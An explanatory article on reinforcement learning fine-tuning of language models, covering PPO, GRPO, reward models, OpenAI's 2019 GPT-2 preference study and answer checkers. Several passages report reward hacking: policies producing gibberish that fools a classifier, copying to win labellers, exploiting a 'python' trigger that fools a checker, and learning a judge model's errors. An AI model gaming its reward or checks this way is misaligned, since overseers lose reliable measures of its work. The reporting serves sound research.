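# Data-efficient reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models toward desired output properties

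## What does reinforcement learning change in a language model, and what counts as data?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage. That training doesn't make the continuation cheerful, helpful or correct. To get such a property, developers fine-tune the model, which means they train it further toward that property on much less material.

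In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores are based on human judgements, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program checks each answer against a known solution or a set of tests.

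Both kinds of feedback can be scarce, because human judges are slow and expensive and good problems with checkable answers take work to find. Data-efficient RL aims to get the same change in a model from less feedback, such as a few thousand human choices, a few hundred problems, or sometimes a single problem. Whether this is plausible depends on how training changes the model's probabilities.

### The objective

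In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt x and the action is the whole answer y, so the model already is a policy. Its probability for an answer, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set the problem up this way for OpenAI's GPT-2, in an experiment that the next section describes. Training looks for the policy that maximises

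E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The first term is the average reward r over the policy's own answers. In the second, ρ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), again over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

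Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalizing the policy as it moves away from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, which matters when the reward is a network's estimate of human opinion. In their style tasks, the human judges looked only at style, so the penalty was also needed to preserve the reference model's coherence and relevance. A program that checks sums stays accurate as the policy drifts, and Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many RLVR projects remove the penalty entirely.

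### What the best policy looks like

The objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

that is, the reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had derived it by 2007; *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this history and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered the result.

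Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a cheerful one with reference probability 0.1 and reward 1, and a neutral one with probability 0.9 and reward 0. At β = 0.5, the cheerful answer's weight is 0.1 × e², or 0.74, and the neutral answer's weight stays at 0.9. Dividing by the sum gives the cheerful answer a probability of about 45%, at a KL divergence of about 0.41 nats. At β = 0.25, its probability rises to about 86%, at about 1.58 nats. A policy that was always cheerful would get the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be 2.3 nats. At β = 0.5, the KL penalty would be 1.15, giving the policy a net score of −0.15, compared with 0.1 for the unchanged reference model.

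Because the solution multiplies reference probabilities, an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out, so in practice "never produced" means "too rare to turn up". If the cheerful answer had started at one in a million, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 would raise it to only about one in 18,000. Training would probably not get even that far, because RL learns from answers the policy has generated, and 10,000 attempts at the prompt have a 1% chance of including the cheerful one.

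Wu and colleagues tested how much this limits real models by comparing models before and after RLVR, giving both up to thousands of attempts at each question. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. The gains came from solving questions more reliably. On a hard graph-colouring task, one trained model was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for its starting model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. A smaller model from another family had a higher share of new successes, about 10%, but it lost more questions than it gained.

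The pattern is similar for individual tokens, with exceptions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where a model's predictions changed most after RLVR. About 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens at those positions had started with a probability below 1% under one training recipe, and almost none had under another. But *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports runs in which "Answer" became the preferred opening word on competition mathematics problems, after starting at an average probability of 1.9% in one model and 0.4% in another. So RL can make a rare token dominant, provided it is common enough for sampling to find. This is mostly good news for someone with little feedback, because if the wanted behaviour is already among the model's plausible answers, the feedback only has to identify it.

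### From scores to changed weights

Nobody can apply the exact solution directly. Turning the weights into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are roughly 10¹¹³ different answers of just 24 tokens. Training therefore approaches the solution in small steps, by the policy gradient:

g = E[A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

The first factor, A, is the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than the policy's average for that prompt. The second is the direction to change the network's weights to make answer y more probable. Training samples some answers, adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable, each in proportion to its advantage, and repeats with the updated policy. Subtracting the average makes the estimate of the update less noisy without changing its expected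 direction. In the two-answer example, the average reward starts at 0.1, so a cheerful answer has an advantage of +0.9 and a neutral one has −0.1.

Ziegler and colleagues included the KL penalty in the reward, training on r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)). This lowers the reward for an answer that has become more probable than it was and raises it for one that has become less probable. Training at β = 0.5 should therefore settle at a 45% probability of the cheerful answer. At that point the reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for the cheerful answer and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for the neutral one. Since neither reward is above the average, training no longer favours either answer.

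#### PPO

A plain policy gradient uses each batch of sampled answers for one step, then discards it. Taking several steps on the same batch would save sampling, but the policy can change too much based on outdated answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits this change by clipping. For every token, PPO tracks the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the batch was generated. Once that ratio has moved more than a set margin, typically 20%, in the direction indicated by the advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. For example, a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.10 gets no further push above 0.12 until the policy samples new answers. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and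 the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without any limit.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes from one round of training to the next, but not its total distance from the reference model, so RLHF with PPO normally also uses a KL penalty to limit that distance. PPO also needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward at each token, which it uses as the baseline for computing advantages.

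#### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. The policy answers each question many times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call GRPO the workhorse of current training on verifiable reasoning problems.

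If the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training raises the probability of each correct answer more strongly than it lowers that of each wrong one. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. Some researchers object to this extra weight on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, and a variant called Dr. GRPO avoids it by not dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert notes that the extra weight may be useful, since the one correct answer to a very hard problem may be the example worth stressing.

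If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, although generating the answers took the same computing time. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight answers on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

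A checker returns the reward as a number, but people find it harder to give one. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues could not get consistent fine-grained scores from human judges, so they showed each judge several answers and asked which was best. This kind of choice, called a comparison, is the usual unit of human feedback. According to Lambert, comparisons are also popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

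To get from choices to numbers, researchers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a reward. They assume that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. With more than two answers, the chance of each is exp(r) for that answer divided by the sum of exp(r) over all of them, so an answer one point ahead of three equally rewarded others has about a 48% chance.

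The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons cannot establish whether an answer is good in absolute terms. This does not affect the training described above, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor any GRPO advantage. The scale of the rewards does affect the optimal policy, since doubling them has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's answers.

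### How this differs from imitation

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), fits the same mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of both SFT and RL as weighted sums of the terms ∇ log π(y|x). The methods differ in where the answers come from and how they are weighted. SFT takes answers from a fixed set of demonstrations, while RL usually samples them from the policy as it changes. SFT gives every demonstration a weight of 1, so it can only train the model toward those answers, whereas RL weights answers by their advantage, which can be negative and train the model away from its own mistakes.

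A demonstration can therefore teach a model something it would almost never have produced itself, but someone has to write the demonstration. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, once with SFT and once with RL, using a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, one of six test sets, the RL model got 41% of problems right at the first attempt and the SFT model 36%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the SFT model solved 67% and the RL model 55%. Across the six sets, SFT never reduced the number of problems within the model's reach, while RL reduced it on four. This is one model and one dataset, but the result fits the theory that RL makes a model's existing successful answers more likely, while imitation can teach it new ones.

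Developers often use the two in sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, first using demonstrations for about 12,700 training prompts, then human rankings of answers to about 33,200 prompts, and finally PPO on about 31,100 prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers.

### Four things to count

Those three figures are all counts of prompts, but only the first two stages used new human work. "Data" can refer to several quantities, and a method may use little of one but a lot of another.

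| Quantity | One unit | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A comparison, ranking or demonstration | Paid human time | 5,000 comparisons (Ziegler and colleagues) |
| Distinct prompts | A question or opening text, for RLVR with a way to check the answer | Finding and checking problems | About 144,000 questions (*DeepSeekMath*) |
| Sampled answers | One answer that the policy generates in training | Computing time | 2 million (Ziegler and colleagues) |
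| Trained parameters | One adjustable weight | Memory and computing time | 774 million (Ziegler and colleagues) |

The GPT-2 experiment appears three times in the table because it used few human comparisons but many sampled answers, 400 for each comparison. This was possible because a trained reward model can score any number of answers without further human judgement. *DeepSeekMath* needed no human comparisons for its RL stage, but it sampled 64 answers per question, or 9.2 million in a single pass through the questions.

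Which kind of data it is most useful to use less of depends on the money and computing time each kind requires. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Sampled answers need no human labour, but generating them can take much of the training time. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took about half the time of each training step on their own workloads, and they cite others' measurements of more than 90% where answers are long.

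Even human labels can be counted in different ways. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so counting pairs instead of rankings makes the same human effort look 6 to 36 times larger. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports matching the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold gain is in labels and doesn't measure how many answers the model had to generate.

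The number of trained parameters is separate from the amount of data, since parameters hold what the model learns and supply no feedback. Developers often freeze the original model and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter (LoRA). This cuts memory use sharply, but training can still use the same number of comparisons, problems and sampled answers.

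## What did 5,000 human choices do to GPT-2?

Before 2019, most research on learning rewards from human choices used video games and simulated robotics. In September of that year, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Two of their four tasks were about style, and required the model to continue a passage from a book in a way that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. The other two tasks were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. About 5,000 human choices were enough for each style task. The main summarising models had 60,000 choices each and learned mostly to copy from the source text.

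### The training pipeline

For the style tasks, the researchers first trained GPT-2 to predict the text of BookCorpus, a collection of books. This fine-tuned model was both the reference model and the starting policy. Each prompt was a passage of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy added 24 more.

Labellers hired through the company Scale AI read a passage with four continuations and picked the best. Offering four at once made better use of the time spent reading the passage. The sentiment instructions asked labellers to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and never to choose sexually explicit or offensive text, even if it was cheerful. Labellers also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had made. In early trials, labellers gave numerical scores instead, but these drifted as the policy changed and labellers adjusted to its new output.

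The reward model began as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. It therefore started with everything GPT-2 had learned about English, and only had to learn from the human choices which qualities of a text to score highly. Training went through the comparisons once, eight at a time, so 5,000 comparisons gave 625 updates. More passes would have risked overfitting, in which a large network memorises a small dataset. The researchers also tried using one network for both the policy and the reward model, but couldn't make it work. The policy trained on 2 million sampled answers and the reward model on at most 60,000 comparisons, so training a shared network to do both tasks well meant repeating the comparisons until it overfitted.

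PPO then trained the policy on those 2 million answers in batches of 1,024, with four passes over each batch. The labellers saw only continuations that ended at a full stop, because these were easier to judge. The programmers therefore added a rule that gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens.

### Holding the KL divergence at a target

In the objective described earlier, β is a fixed number. Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For the style tasks they instead chose the divergence they wanted and let a controller adjust β during training:

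e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15. The error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, which penalizes further drift slightly more. At 9 nats the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Because no step changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 steps, and one noisy measurement has little effect.

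The target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the policy is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Spread over 24 tokens, that is a modest factor of about 1.5 per token.

### What the labellers preferred

The researchers tested the trained models by generating continuations of 1,024 new passages. Three labellers judged each comparison, and the majority decided. The model trained on 5,000 choices beat the untrained one on 88% of passages for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. In one passage, three characters walk up to a senior constable at a police station. The untrained model had the constable ask whether he could help. After sentiment training, one continuation read "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling".

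The sentiment model also beat a rival on 77% of passages. The rival used the same RL method, but its reward came from a classifier that told positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, rather than from a few thousand human judgments on the task itself. Some of the rival's continuations sounded like reviews, such as one in which a character in a story announces "I love this. I love this whole room."

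Training on more than 5,000 choices made little difference. Models trained on 5,000 choices won 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for descriptiveness against models trained on 20,000. Performance fell only with fewer than 5,000 choices, and even 2,500 gave good results for sentiment. The descriptiveness model trained on 2,500 did badly, which the researchers attributed to chance in the RL run. They did not estimate how much results varied between runs, so 5,000 is only a rough threshold.

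Collecting the feedback online made no difference either. The offline models won 50% and 48% of comparisons against models whose labellers had judged the changing policy's answers. So for these tasks, labellers could finish all their work before RL began, using only the original model's answers.

### A simulated labeller

Ziegler and colleagues also ran a test in which the true reward was known, since human judgements can't be checked against one. The Amazon review classifier served as a simulated labeller that always chose the continuation with the highest score. The policy was a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, training on a learned reward model worked nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score.

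This is several times the 5,000 choices that were enough to satisfy human labellers, but the simulated test also set a stricter standard. It measured how close a policy could get to the best possible result on a known score, while the human test measured how often people preferred one continuation to another. The policies also differed in size.

Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could estimate how well the best possible policy would do at a given KL divergence. After 2 million sampled answers, their policies still scored well below that estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap, so both computing time and labels limited performance.

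The same set-up shows why the KL penalty mattered. Without it, the policy produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" for every passage, which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Rewarding varied output instead of closeness to the reference model still produced gibberish.

### How often people agreed

The human labels were much noisier than the simulated ones. The researchers took 100 comparisons from each of two tasks and measured how often two people chose the same one of four answers. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

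| Who chose | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |

These figures come from the study's appendix. Its main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, which appears to be a mix-up.

A reward model can learn from noisy choices because random errors tend to cancel out, but it learns errors that labellers share as if they were part of the task. On sentiment, labellers agreed with the authors slightly more often than with each other. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other more often than with the authors, which would be expected if the labellers shared a standard that the authors did not. These figures have margins of error of up to five points, so the pattern could be chance, but the summaries themselves also suggested a shared standard.

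### Summaries that copied

In the summarising tasks, GPT-2 took up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or a CNN or Daily Mail article as input and generated a summary of up to 75 tokens. Both datasets came with human-written summaries. Many Reddit users end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and the news sites publish short highlights with their articles.

The researchers collected most of their feedback online, meaning that labellers judged the policy's answers throughout training. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. They requested labels faster early in the run, when the policy was changing most, and paused training if the labellers fell behind. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the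 policy generated the text.

Labellers preferred summaries from the model trained on 60,000 choices to those from the untrained model for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. They also preferred them to human-written summaries, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the trained model lost to simply copying the first three sentences of the text, winning only 45% of those comparisons on Reddit and 40% on news. The researchers then looked at where the model's sentences came from and checked 30 summaries per dataset for accuracy themselves.

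| Model | Sentences copied (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| RL from 60,000 choices | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Imitation, then RL | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

RL produced what the researchers called a "smart copier", a model that copied selectively. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did so when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". However, the untrained model also skipped such openings, so the labels may not have taught this behavior.

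One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Labellers were told to mark down information that was not in the text, but were given no instructions about copying. GPT-2 copied occasionally from the start, the copied summaries were true, and training reinforced them. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined sentences in ways that made their summaries false.

But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and gave the overall message better. OpenAI attributed the preference to haste, because labellers could work very quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." With more labels of that kind, the model would only have learned the rule more thoroughly.

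### Why style needed less feedback

The comparisons between models don't clearly support OpenAI's statement that summarising "required 60k human labels". On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices to the 15,000-choice model 79% of the time, but to the 30,000-choice model only 40% of the time. On news articles, they preferred it to the 30,000-choice model 62% of the time and to the 15,000-choice model 47% of the time. Results vary too much between runs to establish how many labels summarising needs. The study provides stronger evidence that 5,000 labels were enough for style, and that 60,000 did not produce the summaries the researchers wanted.

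Ziegler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for style needs little data because language models already represent style. Earlier research had shown that a model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If the network already separates cheerful text from gloomy text, the comparisons only have to show that cheerful text should be rewarded.

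The KL penalty also helped more in the style tasks, where it kept the text coherent and on topic. It could not keep summaries accurate by holding the model close to the original GPT-2, because only 6 of 30 summaries were accurate before fine-tuning. The reward model therefore had to learn accuracy from the labels, along with coverage, repetition and grammar, and how to trade one against another.

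A further difference is how far the useful answers lay from the ones labellers had first seen. An offline reward model for summaries learns from the untrained model's attempts, most of them inaccurate, and must then score a policy that writes quite differently. Offline summarisers trained on 60,000 labels often gave inaccurate summaries, and lost to the online ones on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The study's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

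Subjectivity alone probably isn't the reason, because two authors who shared an understanding of the task agreed with each other about as often on Reddit summaries as on sentiment.

### The sign error

During the project, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to produce natural language with negative sentiment.

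This explanation makes sense if "the reward" means the full training reward, r − β log(π/ρ), and not just the reward model's score, r. Reversing the full reward gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the policy for moving away from natural language and leads to gibberish, as the researchers say. Reversing the penalty a second time restores its proper sign and gives −r − β log(π/ρ). The best policy is then proportional to ρ · exp(−r/β), which produces fluent text of the kind labellers liked least. If "the reward" meant only r, reversing it would already produce fluent negative text, and reversing the penalty as well would produce gibberish.

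Jai and Writer (2024) reconstruct the bug in the same way in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an animated video. They add that OpenAI never published the exact details, so their suggestion that someone deleted a single minus sign is a guess.

An error in the code made training pursue the answers that the reward model scored worst. The labels were correct, and a reward model that can identify the best answers can usually identify the worst ones too. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line.

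### Better labels in 2020

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data quality had limited their results and that online collection had made the problem worse, because a careless labeller's choices could be used to train the reward model before anyone noticed. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit summaries, but they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches and retrained on everything collected so far after each batch.

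They also worked much more closely with the labellers. New recruits went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers paid labellers by the hour rather than by the comparison. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Labellers could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room and at office hours. The researchers dismissed those who performed worst.

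On a set of comparisons between two summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The 2019 figures came from choices among four answers, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap between labellers and researchers had closed.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, even though taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Discarding labels that people had little confidence in made the reward model worse, and excluding the less reliable workers did not help. Once the labellers understood the task, having more data was worth some noise in the labels.

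The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons, about as many as in 2019, but the results were much better. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback, the figure was about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. This model also copied slightly less than its imitation-trained starting point, with 46% of its word pairs matching the post in sequence, against 49%.

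Better labelling can't explain all of the improvement, because the models were also larger and RL started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. In 2019, starting that way had cut the share of copied sentences in summaries of Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

The follow-up also gives reason to doubt that the 2019 labellers were simply careless. On news articles, the new labellers also preferred the first three sentences to the published highlights, rating the sentences 6.2 out of 7 and the highlights 5.5. The researchers examined 20 cases with a large gap and found the judgements reasonable. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. But on Reddit, simple copying did poorly with the new labellers, although it had beaten the human summaries 97% of the time in 2019. The 2020 study had filtered out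 many poor Reddit summaries, which explains part of the change, but such a complete reversal suggests that the 2019 labellers' haste also affected the Reddit results.

The method still took thousands of hours of labelling and, for the larger model, about 320 GPU-days of RL. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. Optimizing the policy too strongly against an early version of the reward model also made the summaries worse.

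### One person and 7,429 ratings

OpenAI released its 2019 code for offline training with the smallest GPT-2. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* (2020), the independent writer Gwern describes three months of trying to use it to improve folk tunes written in ABC notation, a text format for music. Gwern listened to pairs of tunes for about ten seconds each and chose the better one, recording 7,429 ratings in more than 40 hours. Gwern alternated between rating tunes and training the model for about 23 rounds.

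The RL training didn't work. The policy kept collapsing into a single note or phrase repeated to the end of the tune. Gwern would mark such tunes as bad and retrain, but the next run would collapse into a different repetition. A stronger KL penalty did not prevent this. In a final blind test, Gwern preferred the RL model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%), which could be chance if the two models were equally good.

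Part of the trouble was that a rule giving −1 to any text without a full stop was still active in the code. ABC notation rarely uses full stops, so at first almost every tune got the same reward, whatever it sounded like. Gwern found and removed the rule, but other differences from OpenAI's set-up remained. With two consumer graphics cards, PPO ran on batches of 18 samples instead of the 512 in the released settings, and Gwern never searched systematically for better settings. Automatic checks had also added about 18,000 ratings that marked broken or repetitive tunes as worse. Gwern later suspected that these ratings had trained the reward model to detect faulty notation instead of good music.

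Gwern mainly suspected that there were too few ratings, yet OpenAI's style tasks had succeeded with 5,000. OpenAI's labellers, however, chose among four continuations of the same passage, so each choice ranked one continuation above three others. Gwern compared two unrelated tunes, which could differ in key, rhythm, melody and much else, so each choice gave little indication of which difference had decided it. Gwern likens this to running an experiment on random strangers instead of identical twins, which takes far more subjects to detect the same effect.

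## Where can the reward come from when human feedback is scarce?

Each of Gwern's ratings recorded only that one tune was better than another. A person with 40 hours could instead write answer keys, list the criteria for a good answer, correct another model's labels, or write detailed comments. Any of these may yield more training signal per hour than more comparisons would. They also introduce their own errors, and training reinforces whichever errors raise the reward.

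### Programs that check the answer

Programs can score a model's outputs with little human work. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer from the model's text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs a set of tests. People have to supply one answer or one set of tests per problem, and the program can then score millions of sampled answers on its own.

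These programs make mistakes. For example, one that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. When rule-based checkers for mathematics accepted an answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Accuracy also depends heavily on settings that few people look at. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

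Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong programs, because a set of tests can be incomplete. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests 28.5% of the time.

### False rejections and false acceptances

Both kinds of error weaken the reward. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In general, the gap is

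J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate)

If the errors are random, training still pushes the model in the right direction whenever J is above zero, only more weakly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. The open model Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. The formula is only a guide, though, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed. (Entirely random rewards have even improved some models, a puzzle that comes up again with training on a single problem.)

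The two errors differ much more when they depend on something the policy can control. False rejections mostly slow training and somewhat lower final accuracy. The model gets no reward for the correct answers they affect, and if the checker rejects a whole group of them, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Repairing the false rejections in one set of runs raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Policies can also learn to avoid false rejections, as one did by switching to Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English.

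A model can learn to exploit a checker's false acceptances. In an experiment described in the survey, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if they contained a trigger, the word "python". First-attempt accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was instead the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

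The damage depended on the product of how often the starting model produced the trigger and how much advantage the trigger gave, as the policy gradient would predict. False acceptances that the policy can't reliably produce therefore do much less harm. On a set of short programming problems with incomplete tests, such false acceptances inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and did not become more common over 800 training steps.

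This usually makes it safer for a checker to be too strict than too lenient. A small language model can then review only the answers that the checker rejects and recover some of the correct ones. In one test, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. But the small model can also accept wrong answers, and the number it accepted was not reported.

A program can even assign rewards without an answer key, by treating the policy's most common answer to a problem as correct. At the start of one run, only 37% of these majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because even when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward. The method raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. On large training sets, however, training collapsed by about 1,000 steps,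 as the model assigned higher probability to answers that were already likely. In another study, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they picked problems at random.

### Rubrics and judge models

No program can check whether medical advice is sound and complete. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for answers to one particular prompt, and have a language model judge answers against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example rubric for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. Its essential criteria include naming ethanol and explaining the result by the polarity of the two solvents. Extra examples are optional, and an answer loses points for a common misunderstanding about ionic compounds.

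The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a mistake 0.9. In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall.

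Writing rubrics by hand takes expert time. HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Gunjal and colleagues instead had OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers, and compared these with the clinicians' rubrics on HealthBench. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
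|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a score with no guidance | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL, human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL, model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

So people can provide one good answer per prompt instead of a full rubric, with no visible loss. Small differences between these scores mean little. Rubrics of the same kind as those in the last row scored 37.2% in another of the study's comparisons, and removing their importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

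A bigger concern is that GPT-4o mini scored the answers in both training and the main tests, so a policy can do well by learning that judge's errors. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, rubrics gave a relative improvement of up to 7% over unguided scoring, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

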